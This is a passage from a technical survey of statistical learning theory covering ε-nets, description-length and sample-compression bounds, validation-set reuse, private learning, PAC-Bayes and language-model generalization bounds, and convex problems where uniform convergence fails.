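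Geometers study ε-nets, which are sets of points that meet every region of probability at least ε, for any family of regions, such as the half-planes, without reference to learning. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) starts from Haussler and Welzl's theorem that a random set of order (d/ε) ln(1/ε) points is an ε-net with constant probability, where d is the VC dimension of the family. The error regions, where hypotheses in H disagree with a fixed concept, have the same VC dimension as H, because comparing every hypothesis with that concept only swaps the labels at some points. The theorem therefore implies that, with constant probability, every hypothesis in H that fits a sample of this size perfectly has error below ε.

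For half-spaces in two or three dimensions, choosing the points carefully removes the logarithmic factor. In four or more dimensions, some distributions require this factor no matter which points one chooses. A learner that may return any perfect fit therefore needs the factor in the worst case. Hanneke's learner avoids it by not returning an arbitrary perfect fit.

### Weights fixed in advance

The finite-class proofs give every hypothesis an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. With infinitely many hypotheses, equal shares would all be zero, but unequal shares can still add up to δ. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives a bound this way. Before seeing the data, the learner assigns each hypothesis a weight p(h) ≥ 0, with a total of at most 1. Hoeffding's one-sided inequality, applied to a single h with failure probability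 δp(h), gives

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The probability that the inequality fails for at least one hypothesis is at most the sum of δp(h) over all h, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every h at once. Setting p(h) = 1/|H| for every h gives the bound for a finite class.

One way to set the weights is to encode each hypothesis as a bit string so that no string is the beginning of another. The weights p(h) = 2^(−length) then sum to at most 1, and ln(1/p(h)) is the length times ln 2. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a rule that takes 100 bits to describe has a risk at most 6.0 percentage points above its empirical risk. For a rule of 1,000 bits, the margin is 18.7 points.

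By the replacement test, this proof is uniform over all hypotheses with positive weight, but the margin differs for each hypothesis. The family can have infinite VC dimension because no single sample size has to make all the margins small. If we keep only the hypotheses of at most 100 bits, the family is finite and the bound is ordinary one-sided uniform convergence.

Langford also proves that the exact binomial version of the bound is nearly the best possible without further information. For any finite set of weights, there is a learning problem on which the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ². In that problem, each classifier reads its own feature of the input, and the features err independently, like the thousand coins. On real data, the code can record the choices a learning algorithm made in reaching its output. For a collection of standard data sets, the resulting bounds on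 decision trees were always below 1. On some of the smaller data sets, they were tighter than the bound from holding out a fifth of the data.

The bound is neutral between notions of simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any set of weights corresponds to some code, so a short description means only that the hypothesis received a large weight in advance. If the weights suit the problem poorly, every low-risk hypothesis has a wide margin.

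Structural risk minimization applies the same idea to classes instead of single hypotheses. Let H₁, H₂, ... be classes of finite VC dimension, such as the polynomial rules of degree 1, 2 and so on, and give H_n the failure probability δ/2ⁿ. Uniform convergence within H_n then provides a margin for all its members. Let pen(h) be the margin of the first class that contains h. The learner returns the hypothesis ĥ with the lowest value of L_S(h) + pen(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the union satisfies

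L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + pen(ĥ) ≤ L_S(h) + pen(h) ≤ L_D(h) + 2 pen(h)

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds by the choice of ĥ. The learner can therefore compare infinitely many classes on one sample, and doing so loosens the bound only slightly. For polynomials of degree 20 and 10,000 examples, the smaller failure probability adds about 14 to the numerator of the bound, where the growth function already contributes about 165.

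### Examples as a description

A learner can also describe its output by pointing to examples in the sample. This is called sample compression, and it is the subject of Littlestone and Warmuth's 1986 conjecture. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines it using a compressor that selects a few labeled examples, possibly with a short string of extra bits, and a reconstructor that must use only these to produce a predictor that labels the whole sample correctly. For the rectangles, four examples are enough, because the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest men of medium build determine the smallest rectangle around all of them.

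To derive a bound, fix k positions in the sample, say the first, fifth and ninth for k = 3. The predictor reconstructed from the examples in those positions does not depend on the other m − k examples, so they are a fresh test of it. If its risk is above ε, it gets all of them right with probability at most exp(−ε(m − k)). There are C(m, k) ways to choose the positions. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor that some k examples reconstruct and that fits the rest has a risk of at most

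( ln C(m, k) + ln(1/δ) ) / (m − k)

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible predictors, so it adds ln 2 to the numerator. For the rectangles, counting all subsets of up to four men gives a sample size of 218 for a risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence, while the general VC bound required about 880.

Here the family consists of the C(m, k) reconstructed predictors, so the proof is uniform over them but not over H. Unlike H, this family depends on the sample, but the proof still works because the position lists are fixed in advance and each list's predictor is independent of the examples that test it.

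A support vector classifier separates two classes with the hyperplane that has the widest margin. The training examples that determine this hyperplane are its support vectors, and retraining on them alone gives the same classifier. The number k of support vectors is known only after training, so we divide the failure probability δ equally among the m possible values of k from 0 to m − 1. This adds ln m to the numerator of the bound.

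With 10,000 examples, 100 support vectors and 95% confidence, the risk is at most 5.7%. The calculation does not use the number of input features, so the bound holds even when that number is infinite and the half-spaces have infinite VC dimension. With 1,000 support vectors, the bound rises to 36%, so it is useful only if the classifier depends on a small part of the data.

The argument only requires the classifier to label the examples outside the chosen subset correctly. It therefore also covers the common soft-margin version, which allows some training errors, because every misclassified example is a support vector and so belongs to the subset. For learners that make mistakes outside the subset, Shawe-Taylor (2005) extends compression bounds to non-zero empirical risk.

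Shawe-Taylor also applies compression to the perceptron, an older algorithm that starts with all weights at zero. Whenever it misclassifies an example, it adds the input to the weights or subtracts it from them, depending on the label. If the inputs have length at most 1 and some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes, no matter how many times it goes through the data. The examples on which it made those mistakes are enough to rebuild its output.

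For γ = 0.2, the learner makes at most 25 mistakes. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, counting every possible sequence of mistakes bounds the risk of the final classifier by 2.3%. But the final weights are a sum, so the order of the mistakes doesn't matter, and counting only unordered collections lowers the bound to 1.8%.

Compression thus proves learnability for some problems where uniform convergence over H fails. Cai and colleagues include adversarially robust classification and density estimation for mixtures of Gaussians, though for these problems the number of retained examples may have to grow slowly with m. Moran and Yehudayoff proved that the two approaches cover the same classes in binary classification. Their construction needed a number of examples exponential in d, while the new one, found autonomously by the AI system Cogentic running on Gemini 4 Carbon, needs only on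 the order of d² log² d.

The new scheme reconstructs a weighted vote among hypotheses, using an ordering of H fixed in advance. For each labeling of the retained points that H can produce, the first hypothesis in the ordering with that labeling gets a vote. By Sauer's lemma, the number of voters is polynomial in the number of retained points. On the order of d log d further labeled examples determine the voters' weights. The proof that a suitable set of points exists uses an ε-net to separate good hypotheses from earlier ones in the ordering. This is a second use of uniform convergence for perfect fits, in the construction of the scheme.

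Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that order d examples are always enough, and the conjecture is still open. The vote may also lie outside H, but Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, constructs a scheme that always returns a member of H. Its size is again exponential in d.

### Choosing among trained models

In practice, most people choose between models with a validation set, a part of the data that they keep out of training. If someone trains M models and then tests them all on n held-out examples, the finite-class bound applies with the M models as the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every model is within

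√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

of its risk. For one model, 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. For the best of 10,000 models it is 2.5 points, and for the best of a million it is 3.0.

The bound is the same whether each model has two parameters or a trillion, because the family contains only the M trained models, not every model that training could have produced. Ebtekar and colleagues mention that a validation set can in this sense make any class effectively small. The margin can often be narrower still, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for low error rates. Langford recommends computing the interval from the binomial distribution itself, which narrows it from 26–50% to 30–47% for 38 errors on 100 examples. A validation set leaves the learner fewer examples to train on, and for some problems those examples would have let it find a perfect rule instead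 of guessing.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the held-out examples to decide which models to train. People often look at the validation scores, change the model and test again. The later models then depend on the held-out examples, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to them.

An extreme example produces an error of about 29 points. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so every model has a risk of one half. An analyst submits 10,000 models that guess at random, and their validation scores all lie within about 2.5 points of 50%, as the bound implies. The analyst then reverses every model that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 10,000. Each model now agrees with the validation labels slightly more often than chance, and these small advantages add up, so the vote gets about 79% of the validation set right but only 50% of new examples. In 2015, Avrim Blum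 and Moritz Hardt used an attack of this kind to show how a competitor could climb a public leaderboard without learning anything.

The union bound still holds if we count every model the analyst might have submitted. The vote depends on one bit from each of the 10,000 scores, so there are 2^10,000 possible votes, and the margin grows from 2.5 to 59 percentage points. That margin covers the 29-point error but is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

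Releasing less information reduces the count. Suppose a leaderboard announces only new records, rounded to whole percentages, and closes after 20 of them. With 10,000 submissions, the margin is then about 10 points, even if competitors adapt to every announcement.

Reusing test sets has harmed real benchmarks much less than the worst case would suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on the smaller CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and models that did better on the old images had an even larger lead on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test set, the latest models should have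 lost the most. They attribute the drop to slightly harder images instead.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The public scores were visible throughout each competition, while the final scores came from data that the organizers used only once.

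Part of the explanation may be that competing models make many of the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that this is true of ImageNet models, and that it makes a misleading test score less likely than it would be with the same number of independent models. The union bound doesn't account for this similarity. Neither study rules out overfitting when the test set is small or when someone, like the voter above, deliberately exploits the scores.

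### Private learning

Adding noise to the scores also limits what an analyst can learn about the held-out examples. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that an analyst can safely use a held-out set to answer many adaptive questions if the answers satisfy differential privacy, a condition designed to protect personal data. A randomized algorithm is α-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^α.

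The proof that an α-differentially private algorithm generalizes needs no union bound. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, show that if losses lie between 0 and 1, changing one training example changes the expected loss of the algorithm's output on any point by at most e^α − 1. The expected gap between training loss and loss on fresh examples is therefore also at most e^α − 1, which is about one percentage point for α = 0.01. This proof fails the replacement test, since it gives no bound for a hypothesis that a non-private algorithm picked from the same class.

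To learn, the algorithm also needs a low empirical risk, and the guarantee for this does depend on the size of the class. A standard method draws h from a finite class H with probability proportional to exp(−αm L_S(h)/2). With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk of h is within 2 ln(|H|/δ)/(αm) of the minimum. For a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 3.4 percentage points.

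The logarithm here arises because many poor hypotheses together can outweigh a few good ones in the random draw, not from a union over misleading samples. So the logarithm of a count is a sign of uniform convergence but not proof of it. Still, if ln|H| is small enough relative to m for this method to work, it is also small enough for uniform convergence.

Wang and colleagues noticed that all their examples of private learning used uniform convergence "implicitly or explicitly". They asked whether a problem must have uniform convergence to be privately learnable, but could neither prove that it must nor find a counterexample. *Stability is Stable* (2023), on the links between privacy and replicability, explicitly lists uniform convergence as a requirement for several of its results.

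Thresholds on a continuous scale have uniform convergence but no private learner, so the converse is false. This result is due to Chaudhuri and Hsu, and Wang and colleagues give a proof. A simpler version of the proof uses K non-overlapping pairs of nearby heights. Under the i-th distribution, half the men have the lower height of pair i and are not tall, and half have the upper height and are tall. A threshold between the two heights has zero risk, and any other threshold has a risk of one half.

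A learner that gets within ¼ of the best risk with 90% confidence must therefore, on some sample from this distribution, return a threshold inside pair i with probability at least 0.9. Changing at most m examples turns that sample into one from the first distribution. Because the learner is private, it must return a threshold inside pair i with probability at least 0.9e^(−αm) on this one sample, for every i. The pairs do not overlap, so these K probabilities add up to at most 1. But a continuous scale has room for any number of pairs, so we can choose K greater than e^(αm)/0.9, which makes the sum exceed 1, a contradiction.

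In binary classification, every privately learnable class is learnable, so by the fundamental theorem it has uniform convergence. Later work found a stricter condition. According to Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, only classes with finite Littlestone dimension are privately learnable. This dimension comes from the theory of learning from one example at a time. It is at least as large as the VC dimension, and it is infinite for thresholds on a continuous scale.

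Blanchard and colleagues also determine which restrictions on the distribution make every class of finite VC dimension privately learnable. There must be one reference distribution such that any event rare under it is also rare under every permitted distribution, with the same bound for all of them. The pairs of heights violate this condition because each distribution concentrates on a different tiny interval.

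For general losses, the literal answer to the question is no. Wang and colleagues nearly give a counterexample. They consider rules that output yes at only finitely many points, when the correct output is always yes. Uniform convergence fails for these rules under continuous distributions, but a learner that always outputs no is optimal among them and perfectly private.

This example depends on the restriction to continuous distributions, but a small change removes that restriction. In the modified example, each rule has a loss of ½ where it answers yes and 1 everywhere else, and the class includes one more hypothesis whose loss is always 0. A learner that always returns the added hypothesis is perfectly private and has zero excess risk under every distribution. But under a continuous distribution, the rule that answers yes only at the sampled points has an empirical risk of ½ and a risk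 of 1, so uniform convergence fails.

Vapnik's stricter definition of consistency excludes such cases, in which one hypothesis beats all the others on every example. Without them, the question still appears to be open for general losses, since the later characterizations concern binary classification.

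## Bounds that depend on the trained predictor

A bound can give a different number for each hypothesis and still hold for all of them at once. In structural risk minimization, for example, the bound can depend on the degree of a polynomial. The same construction works with quantities that the learner can measure only after training, such as the length of a weight vector. Most bounds for neural networks use this construction.

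### Dividing a class into layers

Take the linear classifiers that label x by the sign of w·x, with inputs of length at most 1. If the learner fixes a limit B on ‖w‖ in advance, the earlier margin bound with γ = 1 adds this penalty to the fraction of training examples with y w·x < 1:

2B/√m + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

But training may return a vector of any length, and the learner has to set B before seeing the data.

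The solution is to prove the bound for many values of B. Let layer j contain the vectors of length at most 2ʲ, and give it the failure probability δ/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities sum to δ over j = 1, 2, 3, ..., so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, the learner computes ‖w‖ and uses the penalty for the smallest layer that contains w.

With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and ‖w‖ = 5, the smallest layer containing w has limit 8, and the penalty is 17.7 percentage points. Guessing a limit of 5 in advance would have given a penalty of 11.2 points. Finer layers remove most of this difference. If each limit is 1% larger than the last, the penalty is 12.6 points. For a vector of length 50, the penalty exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

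The learner can also layer by the margin γ, using a grid of values, and choose γ after training. Each additional quantity used for layering takes another share of δ, which affects the penalty only through a logarithm.

This proof is uniform by the replacement test, with a separate penalty for each vector. The bound favors short vectors and, as with weights fixed in advance, is useful only if that preference suits the problem.

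### Networks that fit random labels

A 2016 experiment made penalties of this kind the main hope for explaining why neural networks do well on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them as usual. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the networks fit the random labels perfectly with few additional training steps. On ImageNet, one network reached 95.2% accuracy on its random training labels. The usual techniques against overfitting did little to prevent this. Yet the same networks do well on new images when trained on the correct labels.

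When the labels are random, no network can do better than 90% error on new CIFAR-10 images, so a network with zero training error has a generalization gap of 90 points. A bound that depends only on the class of networks, the sample size and δ has the same value for random and correct labels, so it must be at least about 90 points for both.

Taking the true distribution into account doesn't make a bound on the whole class useful. If the networks can fit any labels, their Rademacher complexity is ½, so the Rademacher bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. Van Erven proves a converse, which implies that the largest gap in such a class is actually at least 24 points on 50,000 images, with 95% confidence, even when all the labels are correct.

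The experiment left open the possibility that networks trained on correct labels differ measurably from networks trained on random labels, and that a bound could use this difference.

### Spectral norms and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published a bound of this kind in 2017, and Neyshabur and colleagues followed with another in 2018. Both use the margin of an example, which for a network with several classes is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, write the two bounds in a common form. The risk is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most γ, plus a penalty. In the version by Neyshabur and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalty is

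( B k √q / (γ√m) ) · ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_k‖ · √( Σ ‖W_i − Z_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖² )

Here the network has k layers of width q, inputs of length at most B, trained weight matrices W_i and random initial weights Z_i. The spectral norm ‖W_i‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, so the product of these norms limits how much the network can magnify a small change in its input. The last factor measures how far training moved the weights from Z_i, relative to their size. The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Bartlett and colleagues measure this distance with a different norm.

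Networks trained on real labels tended to have smaller spectral norms and larger margins than those trained on random labels, so the penalty at least distinguished the two cases.

### Data-dependent or uniform

People often call such bounds data-dependent, which can be confusing because the norms are properties of the network, not of the data. They usually justify the term by noting that the trained network depends on the sample, so the value of the bound does too. The VC dimension is the same for every sample. The empirical Rademacher complexity is data-dependent in another sense, since it is computed directly from the sample but assigns one number to the whole class.

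One could instead call a norm bound uniform over an implicit subclass, the networks whose norms are no larger than those of the trained network. This subclass depends on the sample, while theorems about uniform convergence concern a class fixed in advance. Layering resolves the mismatch because the layers are fixed before the data arrive and the bounds for all of them hold simultaneously. The sample only determines which layer's bound the learner uses. Both names are therefore accurate, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) combines them when it derives "data-dependent uniform-convergence-based generalization bounds".

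### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter tested the norm bounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For several sample sizes m, they trained networks with five layers of width 1,024, updating the weights after each example, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as m^−0.43, but both bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of at least 4.8.

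The norms are the cause. The penalty has √m in its denominator, so it shrinks only if the other factors grow more slowly than √m. The product of the spectral norms alone grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that even setting γ to the median margin in the training data, which counts half the examples as mistakes, still left a penalty that grew at least as fast as m^0.48. Measuring distance from the centre of the region that training explores, instead of from the initial weights, would not help either, because two networks trained from the same initial weights on different samples ended up further apart as the samples grew.

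Whether the bounds grow with the sample size m depends on how the network is trained. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as m^−0.23, though the test error fell faster, as m^−0.44. For a fixed sample of 16,384 examples, larger batches reduced the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while the test error rose slightly. In a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds hardly changed with m.

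The bounds are still valid, since they exceed 1 and a risk never does. But they don't explain why these networks improve with more data. An older VC bound based on the size of the network falls as 1/√m, which is closer to the measured trend, but it is far too large to guarantee anything. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the difficulty lay in uniform convergence itself, and constructed problems in which every two-sided uniform convergence bound fails.

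### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the layers with a probability distribution. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a prior distribution P over hypotheses. After training, it chooses a posterior distribution Q, which may depend on the sample in any way. The learner predicts by drawing a hypothesis from Q, and L_D(Q) and L_S(Q) are the risk and empirical risk averaged over Q.

The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses drawn from Q. It is zero if Q = P and grows as Q concentrates on hypotheses that P considered unlikely. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

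L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses a slightly tighter form and traces the approach to work by Shawe-Taylor, Williamson and McAllester in the late 1990s.

For the proof, let g(h) = L_D(h) − L_S(h). A result of Maurer implies that, for any fixed h, the expectation of exp(2m g(h)²) over samples is at most 2√m. Since P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds if we also average over h drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the sample satisfies

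E_P exp(2m g(h)²) ≤ 2√m/δ

This is the only step that uses up any of the failure probability, and Q does not appear in it. The rest holds for every sample that satisfies the inequality. For any function f and any Q, the concavity of the logarithm gives

E_Q f(h) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P exp(f(h))

Setting f(h) = 2m g(h)² gives 2m E_Q g(h)² ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so dividing by 2m and taking the square root proves the bound. Because the proof bounds g², it limits the gap in both directions.

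Because this bound holds for all posteriors at once, it is uniform, but over distributions instead of single hypotheses. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is the earlier one for weights fixed in advance, with a slightly larger logarithm. If P is continuous, each hypothesis has prior probability zero and infinite divergence, so the bound covers only randomized predictors. Some hypotheses may then have a large gap between sample error and true error, provided that their total prior probability is tiny. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, hypotheses with a gap above five percentage points have a total prior probability below 10⁻¹⁸.

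For neural networks, a common choice is to add normal noise with standard deviation s to every weight. The prior is centred on the initial weights and the posterior on the trained weights. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2s², a formula that does not include the number of weights. If the weights have moved a distance of 10 and s = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000, and with 60,000 examples and 95% confidence the penalty is about 20 percentage points. More noise reduces the penalty but may raise the training error.

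In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy searched for the posterior that minimized the bound and obtained a non-vacuous bound, one better than guessing, for a three-layer network on MNIST. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, stress that many such results hold only for randomized networks. The network a user would train and run has no randomness in its weights.

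### Language models

For large language models, researchers usually put all of Q's probability on one model and take P from a code, so the penalty depends on the number of bits needed to describe the model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives the standard method, which is to round every parameter to one of a few values (quantization), compress the result losslessly, and count the bits.

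Text adds a difficulty because the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document are not independent. Whole documents could serve as the examples, but a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the model's loss on each training token with its expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text. The resulting guarantee covers new continuations of the training texts but does not directly cover new documents.

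The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, measured in nats. For D training tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens and a model described in b bits, let C be roughly b ln 2/D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the penalty for every model in the code is at most

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C)

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The last term accounts for mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, which keeps the loss finite. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, stores each parameter in three bits, and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the ratio that makes the best use of computing power. Finzi and colleagues put the total penalty at about 1.8 nats, including 0.1 for the loss added by quantization. If the training loss is 2 nats, the bound is 3.8, while uniform guessing gives about 10.8. A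 loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens instead of 50,000.

They evaluated the bound on Pythia models quantized to four bits per parameter. The family ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but they left out the largest model, which failed to quantize properly. The bound improved with model size, but it covers the quantized and smoothed version of each model, not the original.

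A description that lists a model's rounded parameters grows in proportion to the model's size, even if a larger model has not learned more information. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead. A student model samples pieces of text from its own predictions, and a teacher trained on real text selects the ones the student trains on. Anyone who knows the student's initial state, the random seed and the list of selections can repeat the training and recover the student exactly. The code contains only the selections, which take few bits when student and teacher nearly agree.

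Qiu and colleagues trained models on 2 billion characters of web text. As the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give 4.56. With 20 training characters per parameter, the penalty for the largest model was 0.26 nats. On another collection of web text, with models of up to about a billion parameters, the bound was tighter than four-bit quantization would give, even if rounding did not worsen the model's predictions. The bound applies to the student model but not to its teacher. Writing out the code could take a prohibitive amount of computation, but the proof requires only that the code exists and that its length is known.

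Fine-tuning allows much shorter descriptions because they can leave out a base model fixed in advance. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks whose answers a program can check. They trained a teacher model without restrictions, then trained a student to imitate it while changing only a few adjustable numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels.

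Describing only the update makes the penalty in the bound much smaller. With 456,285 mathematics questions, a 5,000-bit update would add a penalty of about 0.06, or six points of accuracy, to the basic description-length bound. Describing the whole model at four bits per parameter would add a penalty of 110, and a penalty of 1 is enough to make the bound vacuous. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the base model and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. The guarantee applies to the quantized student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance. It also requires a base model chosen independently of the fine-tuning questions, so it would not hold if those questions had appeared in the base model's training data.

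Counting bits can still overstate the size of the class, since different parameters may produce the same predictions. Eamaz and Soltanalian add up the prior probabilities of all implementations with identical losses, much as the growth function counts hypotheses with identical labels only once. If two of three equally likely implementations always behave alike, the description length of that behaviour falls from ln 3 to ln(3/2), a reduction of one bit. Their bounds for complete language models are tighter than those from compressing the parameters, and they apply to the quantized model that a company would deploy.

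A guarantee for the original, unquantized model is harder to obtain. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of the original model through a sparse approximation to it. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits, about twice the empirical loss of 7.37 and only slightly below the 15.62 of random guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. Both bounds use a calibration sample of 200,000. With a sample of 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing.

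## Convex problems that can be learned without uniform convergence

By the fundamental theorem, a hypothesis class is learnable in binary classification only if uniform convergence holds. The proof depends on the loss that counts mistakes. With other losses, a learner can succeed even if every sample, however large, makes some hypothesis in the class look far better than it is.

### The general learning setting

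Vapnik's general learning setting consists of a set H of hypotheses, an unknown distribution D over observations z, and a loss ℓ(h, z) that can be any bounded function of h and z. It no longer splits an observation into an input and a label. Risk, empirical risk and learnability are defined as before. In k-means clustering, for example, a hypothesis is a set of k centres, and the loss is the squared distance from z to the nearest centre.

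A hypothesis no longer has to be a function, so the VC dimension of H may be undefined. Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013), in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, suggest measuring the complexity of the functions z ↦ ℓ(h, z) instead. If uniform convergence holds for these functions, the three inequalities still show that ERM learns H.

The converse fails because one hypothesis may have a lower loss than all the others on every observation, as in the modified example for private learning. ERM then always picks that hypothesis, however large the gaps between empirical and expected loss are in the rest of the class. This cannot happen in classification with a class of infinite VC dimension, because some of the original hypotheses already have zero loss on a shattered sample, and no added hypothesis can have a lower loss.

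Vapnik's stricter definition of consistency, called strict consistency, excludes such cases. In symbols, it requires that for every threshold c, as m grows,

inf { L_S(h) : L_D(h) ≥ c } → inf { L_D(h) : L_D(h) ≥ c }

in probability, where "inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for lowest values. A threshold above the risk of the dominating hypothesis removes it from both sides. With this definition, the Key Theorem seemed to settle the matter for every problem that was not trivial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that strict consistency also excludes convex problems in which no hypothesis dominates the others.

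### A coordinate that is never on

Suppose the learner wants to find the centre of a cloud of points, but each observation reveals only some of the coordinates. An observation is a pair (x, α), where x is a point and α is a list of zeros and ones that switches each coordinate off or on. A hypothesis h is a point in the unit ball, and its loss is the distance from h to x, measured only along the coordinates that are on:

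ℓ(h, (x, α)) = √( Σ α[i] (h[i] − x[i])² )

This loss is convex in h, and it is 1-Lipschitz, since moving h by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance.

Let x always be 0, and let a fair coin switch each coordinate on or off in each observation. The best hypothesis is h = 0, which has zero risk. In 10 observations, a given coordinate has a 1/1024 chance of being off every time. With 1,024 coordinates, an average of one is never on, and the chance that at least one is never on is 63%, by the same calculation as in the example of the thousand coins.

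Let j be such a hidden coordinate, and let h move a distance t from 0 along it. The empirical risk stays at 0 because no observation in the sample measures coordinate j, but the risk rises to t/2 because a new observation measures it with probability one half. At t = 1, the gap between the two risks is one half. With infinitely many coordinates, a finite sample leaves some of them hidden with probability one, so the largest gap is at least one half at every sample size.

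The contraction lemma gives linear predictors a bound that does not depend on the dimension, because their loss depends on the weights only through the single number w·x. Here a typical loss depends on about 512 coordinates of h at once.

### A small change that makes ERM fail

In this example ERM may return the hidden direction, but it may also return 0, which is perfect. To take away the good choice, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss:

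0.01 Σ 2⁻ⁱ (h[i] − 1)²

The term pulls every coordinate weakly towards 1 and makes the empirical minimizer unique. Nothing opposes this pull on a hidden coordinate j, so without the restriction to the unit ball, the minimizer would have h[j] = 1 and therefore length at least 1. By convexity, the minimizer within the ball must then lie on the boundary, at length exactly 1.

Every hypothesis of length 1 has a risk of at least ½. The distance along the visible coordinates is at most 1, so it is at least its own square, and the expected square is Σ h[i]²/2 = ½. The risk of h = 0 is at most 0.01. ERM therefore has an excess risk of at least 0.49 whenever some coordinate is hidden, which is always the case with infinitely many coordinates.

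However, a learner that stops slightly short of the exact minimum may well return a good hypothesis. With 10 observations, if the only hidden coordinate is the 500th, the bad hypothesis has a loss on the sample only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵³ lower than that of 0.

### Stability

A learner can also succeed by minimizing the empirical risk plus a penalty:

L_S(h) + (λ/2) ‖h‖²

With 10 observations and λ = 0.9, the penalty keeps h within about 0.011 of 0 along any hidden coordinate, even with the extra term in the loss. The general proof that this works uses stability rather than an analysis of coordinates.

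A learning rule A is uniformly β-stable if replacing any one example in any sample changes its loss on any observation by at most β. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with z_i replaced by a fresh observation z′_i. Since z_i and z′_i come from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes no expectation:

E ℓ(A(S), z_i) = E ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′_i)

The left-hand side, averaged over i, is the expected empirical risk. The expected risk is E ℓ(A(S), z′_i), because z′_i is not in S. Subtracting gives

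E [ L_D(A(S)) − L_S(A(S)) ] = (1/m) Σ E [ ℓ(A(S), z′_i) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′_i) ]

Each term on the right is the difference in loss between two outputs learned from samples that differ in one example, so the expected gap is at most β.

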